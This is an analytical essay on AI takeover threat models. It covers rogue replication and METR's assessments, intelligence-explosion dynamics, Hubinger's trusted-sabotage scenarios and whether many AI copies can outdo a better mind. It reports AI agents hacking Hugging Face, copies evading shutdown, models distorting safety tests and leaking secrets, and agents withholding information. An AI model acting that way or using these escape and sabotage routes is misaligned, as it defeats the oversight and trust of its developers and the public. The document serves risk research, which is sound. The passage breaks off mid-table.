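Events since 2024 have made rogue replication look less remote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports METR's finding that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas replication was thought to require completing tasks that take weeks. In early 2026 METR assessed the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the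 means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days, which METR examined in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

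These events don't show that METR chose the wrong priority, however, because they involved agents that AI companies were running themselves. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk has a similar emphasis. According to METR's review, it covers nine ways a model could create the conditions for a catastrophe. One is escaping and operating independently, and another is a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Most of the others involve interfering with research, code, training data or decisions, which a model could do without copying itself. It still seems reasonable to treat escape as one route among several, though it is no longer reasonable to treat it as a distant possibility.

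### What ARA was for

Some of the disagreement goes back to the purpose of the tests. METR was originally ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. In 2023 its researchers, led by Megan Kinniment, gave AI agents twelve tasks, and the agents managed only the easiest ones. The researchers also introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for an agent's ability to get resources, copy itself and adjust to new conditions without human help.

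According to Ngo, ARA began mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracked more dangerous abilities but was easier and more concrete to measure. He says people then forgot the difference. Ngo also says Christiano expressed regret to him about how much people now treat ARA as a threat in its own right.

A benchmark of this kind is more informative when a model fails. A model that can't pay for a server and keep a program running on it is unlikely to outwit a government's security services. A model that passes might still be harmless, because these are fairly ordinary skills. Ngo first said that most people could do such tasks, then accepted that they would probably take a decent software engineer. Wijk acknowledged that failure is evidence that a model couldn't cause trouble as an independent rogue agent, but doesn't rule out sabotage by a model whose developer has already given it access to everything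 it needs.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, thinks the threat is neglected. He argues that once an open-weight model can earn enough to sustain itself and adapt to avoid detection, getting rid of it would cost far too much, and selection would then favour copies that protected themselves. He gave a 60 per cent chance that AI reaching ARA with "full adaptation", including the ability to hide and resist shutdown, would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. He did not expect the first such systems to kill everyone, and he was unsure whether they would keep improving or level off. Ngo replied that a problem that was "pretty annoying" and might become serious after an unknown number of years hardly justified talk of a point of no return.

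The two sides seem to mean different things by "adaptation". In a test, it can mean recovering from an error message or finding another supplier when the first one refuses. Segerie's 60 per cent applies to a system that can stay ahead of whatever people do to stop it. Such a system already has much of the superior problem-solving that the cognition account describes. Even a perfect score on the twelve tasks would not have shown that a model could stay ahead of people in this way.

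### Being hard to remove and being in charge

A rogue population that levelled off at 9,000 chips could do a lot of harm without gaining runaway influence, even if it had the expertise to help someone build a terrible weapon. It might last as long as email spam, which has survived decades of efforts to stamp it out without giving spammers the power to govern anyone.

To get from persistence to runaway influence, the argument must also assume that the population's ability to get its way will keep growing faster than its opponents' ability to stop it, until it overtakes them. METR's five steps don't include this assumption. A population can earn money, multiply, evade shutdown and do harm while falling further behind its opponents every year.

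More copies alone are unlikely to close the gap. Suppose a developer started with 1.7 million chips and quadrupled its stock every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. To catch up in three years, a population with 9,000 chips would have to grow 23-fold each year, doubling about every 81 days. Copying could easily go faster than that, but the population would need 109 million chips by the end. At $2.50 an hour each, these would cost about $2.4 trillion a year, or 600 times the value of the fraud market in the earlier example.

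A rogue population could do without most of those chips if it got far more out of each one than its opponents did, for instance by discovering better algorithms or winning over the officials who were supposed to shut it down. It would then be relying on the quality of its thinking, so 9,000 chips in one building might serve it as well as 9,000 scattered around the world.

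## The argument that one system could prevail by planning better

The idea that a machine could overtake people through thought alone goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

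Good argued that a machine could become very clever. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and considered how such a machine could become powerful. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argues that our fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. The book also made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term. A project is more likely to gain such an advantage if it can go from human-level to far superhuman ability before its nearest rival catches up.

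In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue goals nobody intended and would win the conflict that followed. By analogy, someone playing the best chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

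The argument has four premises: ability can go far beyond the human level, a lead in ability can grow quickly, better planning leads to power, and opponents can't unite in time to stop the system. It also makes an assumption about propensity, that the system has a goal its opponents would resist. All four premises could be true of a system without such a goal.

### How far ability could exceed the human level

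Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's work in under nine hours, though a month-long experiment would still take a month. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system, so it depends on numbers as well as thought. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, so it might solve problems that people couldn't solve in any amount of time. The cognition account needs a speed or quality superintelligence, because a single copy can be either.

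*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that few real-world tasks will be like chess, which machines already play far better than people. It predicts that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

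A low limit on how accurately anyone can forecast would weaken the argument, because long plans depend on predicting what people will do. Suppose a plan works only if all 20 of its steps go right. If human experts get each step right 90 per cent of the time, their plan works about 12 per cent of the time. A system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would succeed about 36 per cent of the time, which is three times as often, but it would still usually fail.

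However, a good planner would avoid such a plan and prefer short ones with alternatives prepared. It would also concentrate on subjects where skill counts for more than luck, such as software and some of the sciences. AI systems have already beaten human experts at some parts of AI research, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The premise requires a wide margin only in a few useful subjects, which is much easier to defend than a wide margin in everything.

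### When AI does the research

Others would have time to adapt if a wide lead took decades to build, but Good's loop is supposed to build it quickly. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Researchers now usually express these returns as a single number, r.

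Let A stand for ability and C for all the research done so far, and suppose that, in suitable units:

A = Cʳ

Doubling C then multiplies A by 2ʳ. Once AI does the research, C grows at a rate proportional to A, and each doubling of A takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows faster than discoveries get harder to make, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows but doesn't stop.

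| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ability to grow about a thousandfold, if the first doubling takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |

Taken literally, an r of 1.2 gives infinite ability after about four and a half years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explains why that wouldn't happen. Building and testing each new system takes time, and growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero. Training runs alone can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in steps. People would have a chance to stop between steps, though Ord warns that larger steps would give society less opportunity to learn from systems of intermediate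 ability.

### What researchers know about r

The feedback loop might be real and still die out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states, "The existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." The evidence about r comes mostly from comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a new estimate alongside earlier ones, including those in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

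| Estimate by | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Computing power needed for a fixed task | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. The inputs are also rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate.

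Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results and calculated that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation of AI research, if nothing else slowed it. The averages they used imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect it to be less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If it were exactly twice as fast and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. The conclusion would still hold, but the time needed depends on more than r.

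### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth of this kind would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

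The Moore's law example suggests that returns can diminish steeply without stopping an explosion. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. The figure would be lower for researchers' labour alone, because the extra effort included a great deal of equipment. A chip with twice the capacity also isn't twice as good at planning. Even so, whether ideas get harder to find matters less than whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows, which is what r measures.

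Thorstad has a stronger case when he doubts that rapid growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered.

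Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. But the argument only requires growth to last until no rival can catch the leader, and nobody knows whether that would happen before r falls below 1.

Historical data on software is weak evidence about the returns to intelligence itself. Yudkowsky looks instead to human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains kept growing. Yudkowsky takes this growth as a sign that additional brain tissue became more valuable over time, presumably because the wiring improved. If so, the returns to thought were rising. The argument is ingenious, but language and group living could have made a large brain more useful without any improvement in its wiring.

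### Experiments as well as thought

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a system confined to one building has a fixed amount of it. This seems a more serious objection than diminishing returns, because even a very large supply of good ideas might be of little use without the computing power to test them.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. Under a standard economic formula, research labour that grows without extra computing power has only a third of the effect, so r has to be divided by three. All their estimates then fall below 1, with the highest dropping from 1.89 to 0.63.

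In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well thought can replace experiments, using data on hiring and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour appeared to be a good substitute for total computing power, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. But when they instead measured the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, labour appeared to be no substitute at all, which almost rules an explosion out. They had only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. With so little data, the result depends largely on the choice of formula.

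Software progress could also speed up greatly despite a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula in which even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That would fit a year of progress into 12 days, though it would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some of the most valuable algorithmic changes pay off mainly in very large training runs, so a developer with fixed hardware might not benefit from future discoveries of this kind.

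The building's isolation also affects how the system could improve itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the loop in which AI writes better software from the one in which it designs better chips. The system could run the first loop inside the building, but it would need outside manufacturers to make the chips it designed.

### What the formula counts

The intelligence explosion is the central idea of the cognition account, yet, oddly, most models of it describe growth in the number of AI researchers. In these models, the variable A usually measures efficiency, and doubling it lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". Ho and Whitfill make a similar criticism and add that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have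 little impact on the world.

Tadepalli tries to deal with this by separating efficiency from capability, which in this model means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers must wait for humans to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same limited workforce is spread over more tasks. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, both improved fast enough 49 per cent of the time, though Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases.

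On this model, a system that got cleverer but could not increase the amount of work its hardware did would not set off an explosion. It would need more copies or faster ones, though they could all run in the same data centre. The r condition therefore supports an account between the other two, in which a workforce of AI researchers grows in one place.

### Turning plans into power

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that ability leads to power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power (the ability to change one's environment). An AI system could be far more capable than any person and still have very little power, because people decide what it may access and which of its proposals to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling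 AI.

Chess makes a superior planner look stronger than it is, because both sides start with the same pieces. The best programs can start a piece or more down against strong players and still win, but with only a king and a pawn against a full set they would lose to an ordinary club player. The system in the data centre may start with no money, no legal standing and no physical body. It is hard to say how much ability it would need to make up for that, because nobody has observed a contest between a superintelligence and a government.

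The best reply is that people will hand over control themselves, bit by bit, so a system that wanted power might only need to be useful and wait. A company that lets a capable system manage its purchasing or write its software gains an advantage over one that checks everything, and after a few years it may be unable to work any other way. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that control is a choice, but companies that keep control give up more as the system gets better.

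Gaining power in this way would still involve physical delays. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials, and regulation all take time. A plan that depended on inventing and mass-producing a new weapon would therefore give opponents years to notice it, though a plan that worked through persuasion or software might not.

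### Whether opponents could combine in time

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist, did not deny that AI could lead to very fast growth, but he doubted that the growth would be local, meaning confined to a single project that outgrew everybody else. In his view, progress comes from many separate improvements, and groups that trade with one another, copy each other's ideas and hire each other's staff tend to advance together. Even very rapid growth would then leave the leader with rivals nearly as strong.

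The AI industry has so far looked more like Hanson's picture, with several companies close together at the front and open-weight models within about a year of them. Whether it stays that way depends partly on r, because a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose r is 1.2 and the leader is twice as able as a rival six months behind it on the same growth curve. After about 27 months the leader is more than four times as able, and after 41 months about 29 times. With an r of 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks. Ord gives the widening gap as one reason recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

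To have a decisive strategic advantage, a system must be able to beat its rivals combined, not just one at a time. If there are five rivals, each six months behind, and their abilities simply add up, together they start two and a half times as able as the leader. In the r = 1.2 example, they stay ahead of it for nearly two and a half years. That is long enough for governments to act if they realise what is happening and trust one another enough to cooperate. The period would be much shorter if r were higher or the lead longer.

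Secrecy would use up some of that time. Companies use their most capable systems internally first, so an outsider might not know that the race had changed. But rivals who suspect it has may not wait for proof. Chan and colleagues warn that states could threaten or take preemptive action if they fear that another state will turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They also write that the existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Opponents would thus have to combine early, when the danger is still speculative and cooperation is hardest to justify.

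This seems the weakest of the four premises. A fast enough explosion might make it true, but the evidence for an explosion that fast is the same uncertain evidence about r and computing power.

### Sabotage from a trusted position

A system could do lasting damage without any of this. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a weaker version of the threat in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), in which people already trust a system of roughly human-level ability with important work. The system stays where its developer or a customer put it and uses that position to further its own goal.

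In Hubinger's main example, an AI company relies on a model to help with safety research, including tests of the model itself. The model distorts the results so that the company fails to notice the model's hidden goal and builds successors that share it. In the other example, a model that government staff use as an assistant passes secrets to a rival country. In both cases, the model must understand its situation, make a good plan, follow it consistently and avoid suspicion. It doesn't have to be smarter than the best people, since an employee with the same access might manage something similar.

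Hubinger doesn't think a human-level model would usually take over the world itself. He expects most of the direct takeover risk to come from more intelligent systems, but thinks events may go wrong earlier, around the time when AI replaces humans in most safety research. By the time a superintelligence had a decisive strategic advantage, a weaker model might already have determined the superintelligence's goals. Ord likewise warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single unaligned AI corrupt all its successors.

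This version avoids most of the objections in this section. It doesn't need an r above 1, because ordinary progress would eventually produce the successors. It also doesn't need help gaining access to the world, because people have already granted it. The difficulty is keeping the plan secret through many checks over a long period. One clear piece of evidence could end the plan, while the company could recover from many mistakes.

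Hubinger's scenarios involve copies, although the system doesn't spread. A company would run many instances of the model for different tasks, and these would have to act on the same plan, perhaps without any way to communicate. Since they are copies of one model, each might work out what the others would do. The developer starts the copies and pays for them, so they would face none of the obstacles that escaped copies face.

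### Whether the plan would call for copies

The system in the first section ran in a single data centre and never copied itself. A very capable system with ambitious goals probably wouldn't choose to stay that way. A copy elsewhere could keep running if someone cut the power to the data centre, and more copies could do more work. The fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets out of its developer's control and runs on other hardware, although the book's argument is about intelligence.

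A system may also have reasons not to copy itself. Every copy needs hardware, leaves traces and might reveal the plan. A system that its owner trusted could lose that trust by making one unauthorised copy. It might do better to persuade people to protect it, or to act through other software.

A system that plans better might not have to choose between planning and replication, because its owner would probably make the copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. A company with a system better than any human expert would hardly use it to answer only one question at a time. Considering a single copy helps separate the cognition and replication accounts, but it isn't a realistic forecast.

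If a system copies itself as part of a plan, we could call copying a means and planning the driver. This is reasonable when the system has other means available. If defenders prevented all copying, it could still prevail by persuading its owner or by designing something that people decide to build. But if the system would fail without copies, they are as necessary as the plan, and defenders can stop it by blocking either.

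Whether a system would need to replicate to prevail probably depends on how capable it is. A system only slightly more capable than people would have few ways to reach its goal, so preventing it from copying itself might be enough to defeat it. One far more capable than people could probably find another way, so blocking any single method would matter less.

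## Whether many copies can do the work of a better mind

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more able than people could still defeat humanity by rivalling it in population and resources. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He set aside why the systems would want to do this and assumed that they would coordinate against people. He returned to this "AI population explosion" in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

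### From training to a population

The argument relies on a difference in cost. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has just trained one also has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and applied them to a first human-level system, built in about 2036. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second:

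10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million years

The training hardware could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and, Karnofsky notes, more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. He expected the number to rise, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the same chips.

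Karnofsky's training figure of 10³⁰ operations now looks much too high. An H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so all of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would have needed about a year at full speed to reach that total. No training run up to then can have come close, yet models trained with far less compute now solve famous problems in mathematics. If a human-level system needed only a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, the same division would give about 317,000 copies.

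Karnofsky's figure for running a model, 10¹⁴ operations per second, has held up better. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which about 10,000 agents wrote some 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens per second each. A model does roughly two operations per token for every parameter it uses. At that speed, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each agent if it used all of them for every token, and about 4 × 10¹³ if it used only a tenth, as many large models do. Karnofsky's figure lies between the two. This check is rough because it leaves out the text the agents read and because the size of OpenAI's model is not public.

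A company can also run copies on more hardware than it used for training. OpenAI's 1.7 million chips could run 34 million copies at 10¹⁴ operations per second each if every chip worked at its theoretical peak. A more cautious estimate of two copies per chip gives 3.4 million. Both estimates put the starting population below 100 million.

It would also be expensive. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, or a little over $7 per agent-hour. Running 317 million such agents for a year would cost about $20 trillion. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company's executives put the cost of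 solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

None of this refutes Karnofsky, because a few million tireless experts would still be a larger research workforce than any company has ever employed. But he says little about how their work would combine. To people who hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check, he replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, which treats ability as something that can be measured by counting AIs.

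### Chimpanzees and a chess game

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about this in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky stressed how much difference a better brain makes. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet no number of chimpanzees could have built a rocket. Hanson gave more credit to sharing knowledge. Humans became powerful once they could copy one another's innovations, and a person who grew up alone would invent very little.

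The two explanations are more compatible than they appear in the debate. Chimpanzees gain little from numbers partly because they can pass on so little of what they learn, and the ability to pass on learning depends on the individual brain. A population of AI copies would have this ability from the start, since copies can write to one another and share exact notes. But they would lack the variety of a human population, because even three million copies of one model would all have had the same training.

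A chess game from 1999 illustrates both points. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people who chose each move by internet vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was close. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, mainly because a few strong players published their analysis and many of the others followed it. This let the group find and adopt its members' best ideas. Fifty thousand beginners with no analysis to follow would have lost quickly.

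### Errors that copies share

The simplest way to combine many opinions is to average them. If each copy's error has the same variance, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of the average of N answers, as a fraction of a single copy's, is:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Averaging the answers of more copies reduces the error from independent mistakes, which cancel out, but not the error from mistakes that every copy makes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit for votes on right-or-wrong questions.

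| Copies | Error variance left if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 90.01% |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the judgments of 1,000 copies, or even a million, cuts the error variance by slightly less than half. The average is therefore slightly less accurate than that of two independent judges who are each as accurate as one copy. A single system with 40 per cent of a copy's error variance would be more accurate than any number of copies.

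In tests, the correlation is often much higher than 0.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across the questions. Averaging the answers of teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas independent guesses with no consistent bias would have reduced it by about three-quarters. Each model repeatedly misjudged the same questions in the same direction, even though its copies did not influence one another.

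Discussion didn't help much. After three rounds of debate, team members agreed far more closely, but their shared error was as large as before. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that thirty debating copies produced no more variety of answers than one copy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Of the remedies they tried, only mixing different models raised the limit.

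Both studies used mostly small models. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among those from the same developer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several of the most capable, and found that all of them failed on the same 5 per cent or so of a set of mathematics problems, an estimate based on only 17 problems. Combining models rarely beat using the best one alone.

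### When somebody can check the answer

Averaging and voting are poor ways to use copies when only one of them needs to be right. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. However, the copies may have no way to recognise the right answer.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič tested small models on school mathematics problems. The models mostly had to answer before explaining themselves, and were right 34 per cent of the time. In a team of 30, at least one member was right on 54 per cent of the problems, but choosing the most common answer captured almost none of that gain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap among 15 different models. At least one was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions,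 but the majority was right on 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Large numbers of copies are therefore most useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check reliably. For example, a computer can verify a proof or run a program's tests. Copies are much less useful for judgements that nobody can test in advance, such as how a government will react to an ultimatum. A plan to take power would involve both kinds of problem, and a failed attempt might alert the other side, so the copies could not try 300 plans and keep the one that worked. Even where checking is easy, extra copies don't help with a problem that the model cannot solve at all.

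### Dividing the work

Human organisations get most of their advantage from dividing up work, and much less from having many people answer the same question. AI agents can also divide up work, but with very uneven results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, keeping the total computing budget the same. Teams with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than single agents on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams and single agents performed almost equally well.

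Extra agents also helped less when a single agent already performed well. In the first version of the study, they tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent on its own. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls this a practical rule rather than a universal law. This caution is reasonable because the threshold depends on the tasks as much as on the models, and a score of 90 per cent leaves little room for improvement.

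Cooperation is also a skill, and it doesn't necessarily improve with the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of agents told to maximise their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing largely fixed this, so the problem may not last.

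One result favours numbers more clearly. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that teams of small models could outperform much larger single models on tasks that required a lot of tool use. However, performance depended mainly on the directing model's ability, and giving the other models time to reason helped little or made results worse. This makes the result closer to the cognition account than the phrase "small agents" suggests.

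### A thousand agents, and ten thousand

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported collaboration among more than a thousand agents. A more informative experiment from Microsoft Research, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), gave groups of identical agents six hours to rebuild a piece of software from scratch without seeing its code. No agent was in charge. Each chose its own part of the job, told the others, and merged its work into a shared version.

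On the five hardest programs in the test set, the average share of tests passed rose from 19 per cent with one agent to 29 per cent with 128. The researchers took one program, the document converter pandoc, up to 1,024 agents:

| Agents | Tests passed on pandoc |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% |
| 128 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% |

Each doubling of the number of agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 after that. The larger groups also organised themselves in more elaborate ways without being told to. Groups of eight agreed on how their parts would fit together, groups of 128 began to choose reviewers by their experience, and among the 1,024 agents, some specialised in merging the others' work.

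These gains came from adding agents, because the model was the same throughout. But Zhan and colleagues fixed the time, not the computing power, so the largest group used up to about a thousand times as much computing power as the single agent. A single agent given more time might have achieved some of the same improvement. A thousandfold increase in agents raised the score by a factor of 1.6 and still left almost half of the tests failing.

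OpenAI's mathematics run in September 2026 was ten times larger. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow an initially smooth flow to break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits a group of 10,000 agents with showing that they do. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another OpenAI system then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

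The agents ran on an internal model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so their result does not prove that many copies can do the work of a better mind. The jump in the model's performance was one of the reasons OpenAI launched the effort. The company also replaced the model with a further trained version during the run. Staff chose which versions of the problem to hand out, moved agents over from other problems, and had another AI system collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups. A group of nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.

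OpenAI hasn't reported running the same problem with fewer agents or an older model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result was due to the number of agents. The result does show that 10,000 agents can work on one hard problem without getting hopelessly in each other's way, at least when a computer can check the answer.

### A population threshold

If larger groups of copies can do things that smaller groups cannot, one of those things might be increasing their own numbers. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, this creates a population threshold, which does not exist when copies act alone.

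Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer in poisoned water than a goldfish on its own. For AI agents, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the whole population works on one shared attempt at a time to add members. The chance of success for a population of N is:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

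Here p₀ is the measured chance for a test group of size N₀, and β is the collaboration gain, which describes how quickly the remaining chance of failure falls as the group grows. In their illustrative case, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time and β is 0.035. Each doubling then reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent of its value:

| Agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% |
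| 32 | 12.2% |
| 64 | 14.3% |
| 128 | 16.3% |
| 256 | 18.3% |
| 512 | 20.3% |

The population breaks even when additions match losses, which in this case requires a 20 per cent chance of success. The threshold lies between the last two rows, and solving the equation for N gives it exactly:

N = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a population bound to shrink, and might conclude that the model was safe no matter how many copies were running.

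The exponent in that calculation is nearly 29, so modest changes in the inputs can change the answer a lot. The figures below come from the same formula with one input changed at a time.

| Change to the illustrative case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
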